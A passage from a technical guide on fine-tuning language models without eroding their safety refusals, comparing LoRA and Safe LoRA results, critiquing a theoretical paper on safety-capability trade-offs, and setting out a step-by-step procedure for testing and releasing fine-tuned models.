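A developer who wants the highest accuracy within a limit on harmfulness would choose as follows:

| Highest harmfulness allowed | Choice | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | LoRA | 68.5% |
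| 5.1%, the aligned model's rate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.8% |
| 3% | Safe LoRA, safest | 49.7% |
| 2% | none of them | – |

Tightening the limit from 7% to the aligned model's own rate lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, or nine of the 1,319 test problems. Tightening it further to 3% lowers accuracy by another 18 points, leaving the model hardly better at maths than the aligned one. Together, the two changes reduce harmfulness from 3.2% to 2.5%, a difference of about a dozen of the 1,840 requests, which is within sampling error. A developer should therefore avoid setting the limit more finely than the test can measure.

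The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ordinary LoRA. The researchers picked the LoRA model by accuracy alone, so one from another epoch or with another rank might have met the 5.1% limit with almost the same accuracy. They also don't report over-refusal, which rose sharply when another study applied Safe LoRA to a Llama model.

Safe LoRA sometimes produced less accurate and more harmful models than ordinary LoRA. Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on science questions with ordinary LoRA had an accuracy of 77.7% and a harmfulness rate of 5.7%, which met a limit set at the aligned model's rate of 6.8%. The most accurate Safe LoRA model scored 75.9% and 9.7%, and the safest scored 67.8% and 6.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, the most accurate Safe LoRA model was again less accurate than the ordinary LoRA model (69.9% against 74.1%) and more harmful (6.7% against 3.6%).

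On school maths with Qwen3-4B, by contrast, both Safe LoRA models were more accurate and less harmful than the LoRA model. A method's name or published average is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on a given model and task.

### A theory of the trade-off

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) study how much a model's safety must decline for a given gain in task performance. They analyse two ways to protect safety during fine-tuning. One limits the loss on a set of safety examples, much as replay does. The other limits the distance between the new weights and the aligned ones.

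They measure the loss of safety by how much less likely the model has made the answers from the original safety training:

$$G_s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_s(y \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request from the safety training, $y$ is an answer to it, and $\mu_s$ gives the probabilities the training aimed for. The gap is zero if the model matches these probabilities exactly. A second gap, $G_f$, similarly measures how far the model is from fully learning the new task.

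To limit the safety loss, the developer adds it to the task loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{safety}}$$

The safety examples are usually substitutes for the original ones. Chen and colleagues assume that log-probabilities stay within fixed bounds and that the model is flexible enough to match the target answers. They also assume that training finds the best possible solution. Then, for some constant $c$,

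$$G_s \le \frac{c}{\lambda} + (\text{mismatch between substitute and original safety data})$$

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x \text{ in both}} \hat D(x)\, \text{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x)\big)$$

The mismatch depends on both the inputs and the answers. In the second formula, $\hat D(x)$ is the share of safety examples with input $x$, and the KL divergence compares the safe answers $\hat\mu$ with the task's answers $\mu_f$. The sum includes only inputs that appear in both datasets. If these make up 1% of the safety examples and the divergence is 5, a weight of 0.5 raises the task loss by at most $0.5 \times 0.01 \times 5 = 0.025$.

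If the datasets have no inputs in common, the sum is zero, and the model can learn the task fully no matter how heavily the developer weights safety. The paper's theorems give only upper limits on how much a developer can lose. They do not prove that learning a task must reduce safety, although the paper's title refers to fundamental trade-offs.

The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the task's answers on task inputs and safe answers on all others. If such a model exists, task performance and safety conflict only where the same input needs two different answers, but real training may not find that model. The theorem also treats two inputs as unrelated unless they are identical, so it can't explain why fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens refusals so much more than fine-tuning on school maths does.

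For the distance limit, the developer trains on the task but keeps the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the aligned weights $\theta_0$. Chen and colleagues assume that the safety loss changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance in that region. It follows almost immediately that

$$G_s(\theta) \le G_s(\theta_0) + L_s\,\epsilon$$

They also assume that the slope of the task loss changes at a limited rate, $L_f$, and conclude that

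$$G_f(\theta) \le G_f(\theta_0) - \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{2L_f}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at the aligned model. This second bound can't be right for very small limits. It promises the same improvement whatever $\epsilon$ is, but at $\epsilon = 0$ the model can't learn anything. The proof relies on a step of length $\lVert g \rVert / L_f$, which has to fit within the limit. When it doesn't fit, the same argument guarantees an improvement of only

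$$\epsilon \lVert g \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2} L_f\, \epsilon^2$$

With this correction, a tight limit does involve a trade-off. The guaranteed task improvement and the possible loss of safety both grow roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$. The trade-off is favorable when, around the aligned model, the task loss is steep and the safety loss is flat. But developers don't know $L_s$ in advance, so they still have to try several limits and test each model.

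Both kinds of guarantee concern loss rather than refusals, but by Pinsker's inequality, the average refusal rate on these requests can differ from its target by at most $\sqrt{G_s/2}$. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, the gap $G_s$ could be no more than 0.0002 over entire answers, which is far too strict to be practical.

Chen and colleagues used Orca, a general instruction set, as the safety data, so their experiments don't test refusals either. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, then fine-tuned it on other datasets with LoRA, using weights $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 to trace the trade-off. When Alpaca questions were substituted for Orca, answers from GPT-4 preserved more of the model's performance on Orca than answers from an older model, presumably because GPT-4 had also written Orca's answers. A dataset of code changes, which has little in common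 with Orca, left the smallest gap on the new task. The distance limit preserved performance on Orca well but held back learning of the new task more than the added safety loss did.

The most useful result for developers is that substitute safety examples work better the more closely their answers resemble the original ones. The aligned model's own answers or logits are therefore the obvious choice, and matching logits came closest to preserving the original behaviour in the replay experiments. It also makes sense to look for training examples that answer a request the model should refuse, because the theory predicts a direct conflict only in those examples.

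### What hosted services let developers change

A developer who fine-tunes through a company's service controls fewer settings. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* lists the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning rate multiplier. For direct preference optimization, OpenAI adds $\beta$, which controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists the same three basic settings for the Foundry service, plus a random seed. Foundry trains with LoRA, but the list doesn't include the rank, $\alpha$ or the choice of matrices.

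The learning rate multiplier scales the learning rate from the model's original pretraining, and Microsoft suggests values from 0.02 to 0.2. Outsiders rarely know the original rate, so they can't convert the learning rates in published experiments into multipliers, but they can still try multipliers from low to high. Microsoft's automatic batch size is 0.2% of the number of training examples, up to a maximum of 256, which gives about 500 updates per epoch for most datasets.

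OpenAI recommends starting with the default settings. It suggests adding one or two epochs if the model doesn't follow the training data closely enough, and raising the learning rate multiplier if training doesn't converge. This advice concerns only performance on the new task, so a developer who follows it should test again after each change whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

Both services keep only the models from the last three epochs, so a developer can't go back to the first epoch of a five-epoch run. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft also lets developers pause a run to create a checkpoint, which they can use once it passes a safety evaluation.

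OpenAI and Microsoft run their own safety checks on fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories, such as violence, self-harm instructions and illicit advice. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails any of them. But a fixed threshold doesn't show how much safety a model has lost, since a very safe model could get considerably worse and still pass. OpenAI also tells developers to run their own evaluations. Microsoft checks fine-tuned models for harmful answers before developers can deploy them.

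OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

### A working procedure

The steps below cover a project from the first test to release. The note after each heading shows whether the step is based mainly on evidence or on judgement.

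1. Measure the aligned model (evidence). Run the measurement protocol and the new task's own test on it, because starting rates differ widely. Divide the test sets in two, with one part for choosing settings and the other for the final check. Joshi and colleagues chose settings with 300 WildJailbreak prompts and reported results on the other 1,910.

2. Set the limits before training (judgement). Write down the lowest useful task accuracy, the highest harmful compliance on each benchmark, the highest over-refusal and the budget for other abilities. No experiment can decide how much harm is acceptable, which depends on who will use the model and for what. Deciding early makes it harder to bend the limits later to suit a favourite model.

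3. Examine the data (evidence). The dataset had a very large effect on refusals in the 138-model study. Remove harmful examples and look for answers that conflict with the model's refusals. If there are several possible datasets, a trial of 25 to 50 updates on each can expose the worst ones.

4. Choose a training method (partly judgement). Start with LoRA for a text model, since the direct comparisons favour it. They didn't hold task accuracy equal, though, so full fine-tuning at a low learning rate is worth trying if LoRA learns too little.

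5. Search the learning rates (partly judgement). Use the short search, but move to a lower rate whenever a model exceeds any of the limits, including those on safety. Test refusals during the first epoch and after every epoch. Among the models that pass, keep the ones with the best task scores. The original search worked well for average ability, but nobody has tested this version with safety limits.

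6. Repeat the best two settings with at least three seeds (evidence). Harmful compliance can vary by more than 20 points between seeds. Preferring the setting whose worst seed still passes is a judgement, but a cautious one.

7. If nothing passes, change the procedure (partly judgement). Replay has the strongest evidence, and merging with the original weights is the cheapest to try. Compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning under the same limits, because a protective method can backfire. Hossain and colleagues tested Lisa, a method designed for training data that contain harmful examples. On harmless data, attack success reached 39% with Lisa, compared with 12% to 25% for ordinary LoRA and another protective method.

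8. Check the exact model for release (evidence). Use the held-back requests, the final system prompt and human readers. The upper end of the error range should lie below each limit, not just the measured rate. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 100 requests, its true rate could still be about 3%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 requests without a failure.

9. If the model fails, go back to step 5 or accept less (judgement). The developer can lower the task goal, or use the aligned model with better instructions instead of fine-tuning it. A new candidate needs new held-back requests, because choosing repeatedly on the same ones would eventually produce a model that passes by luck.
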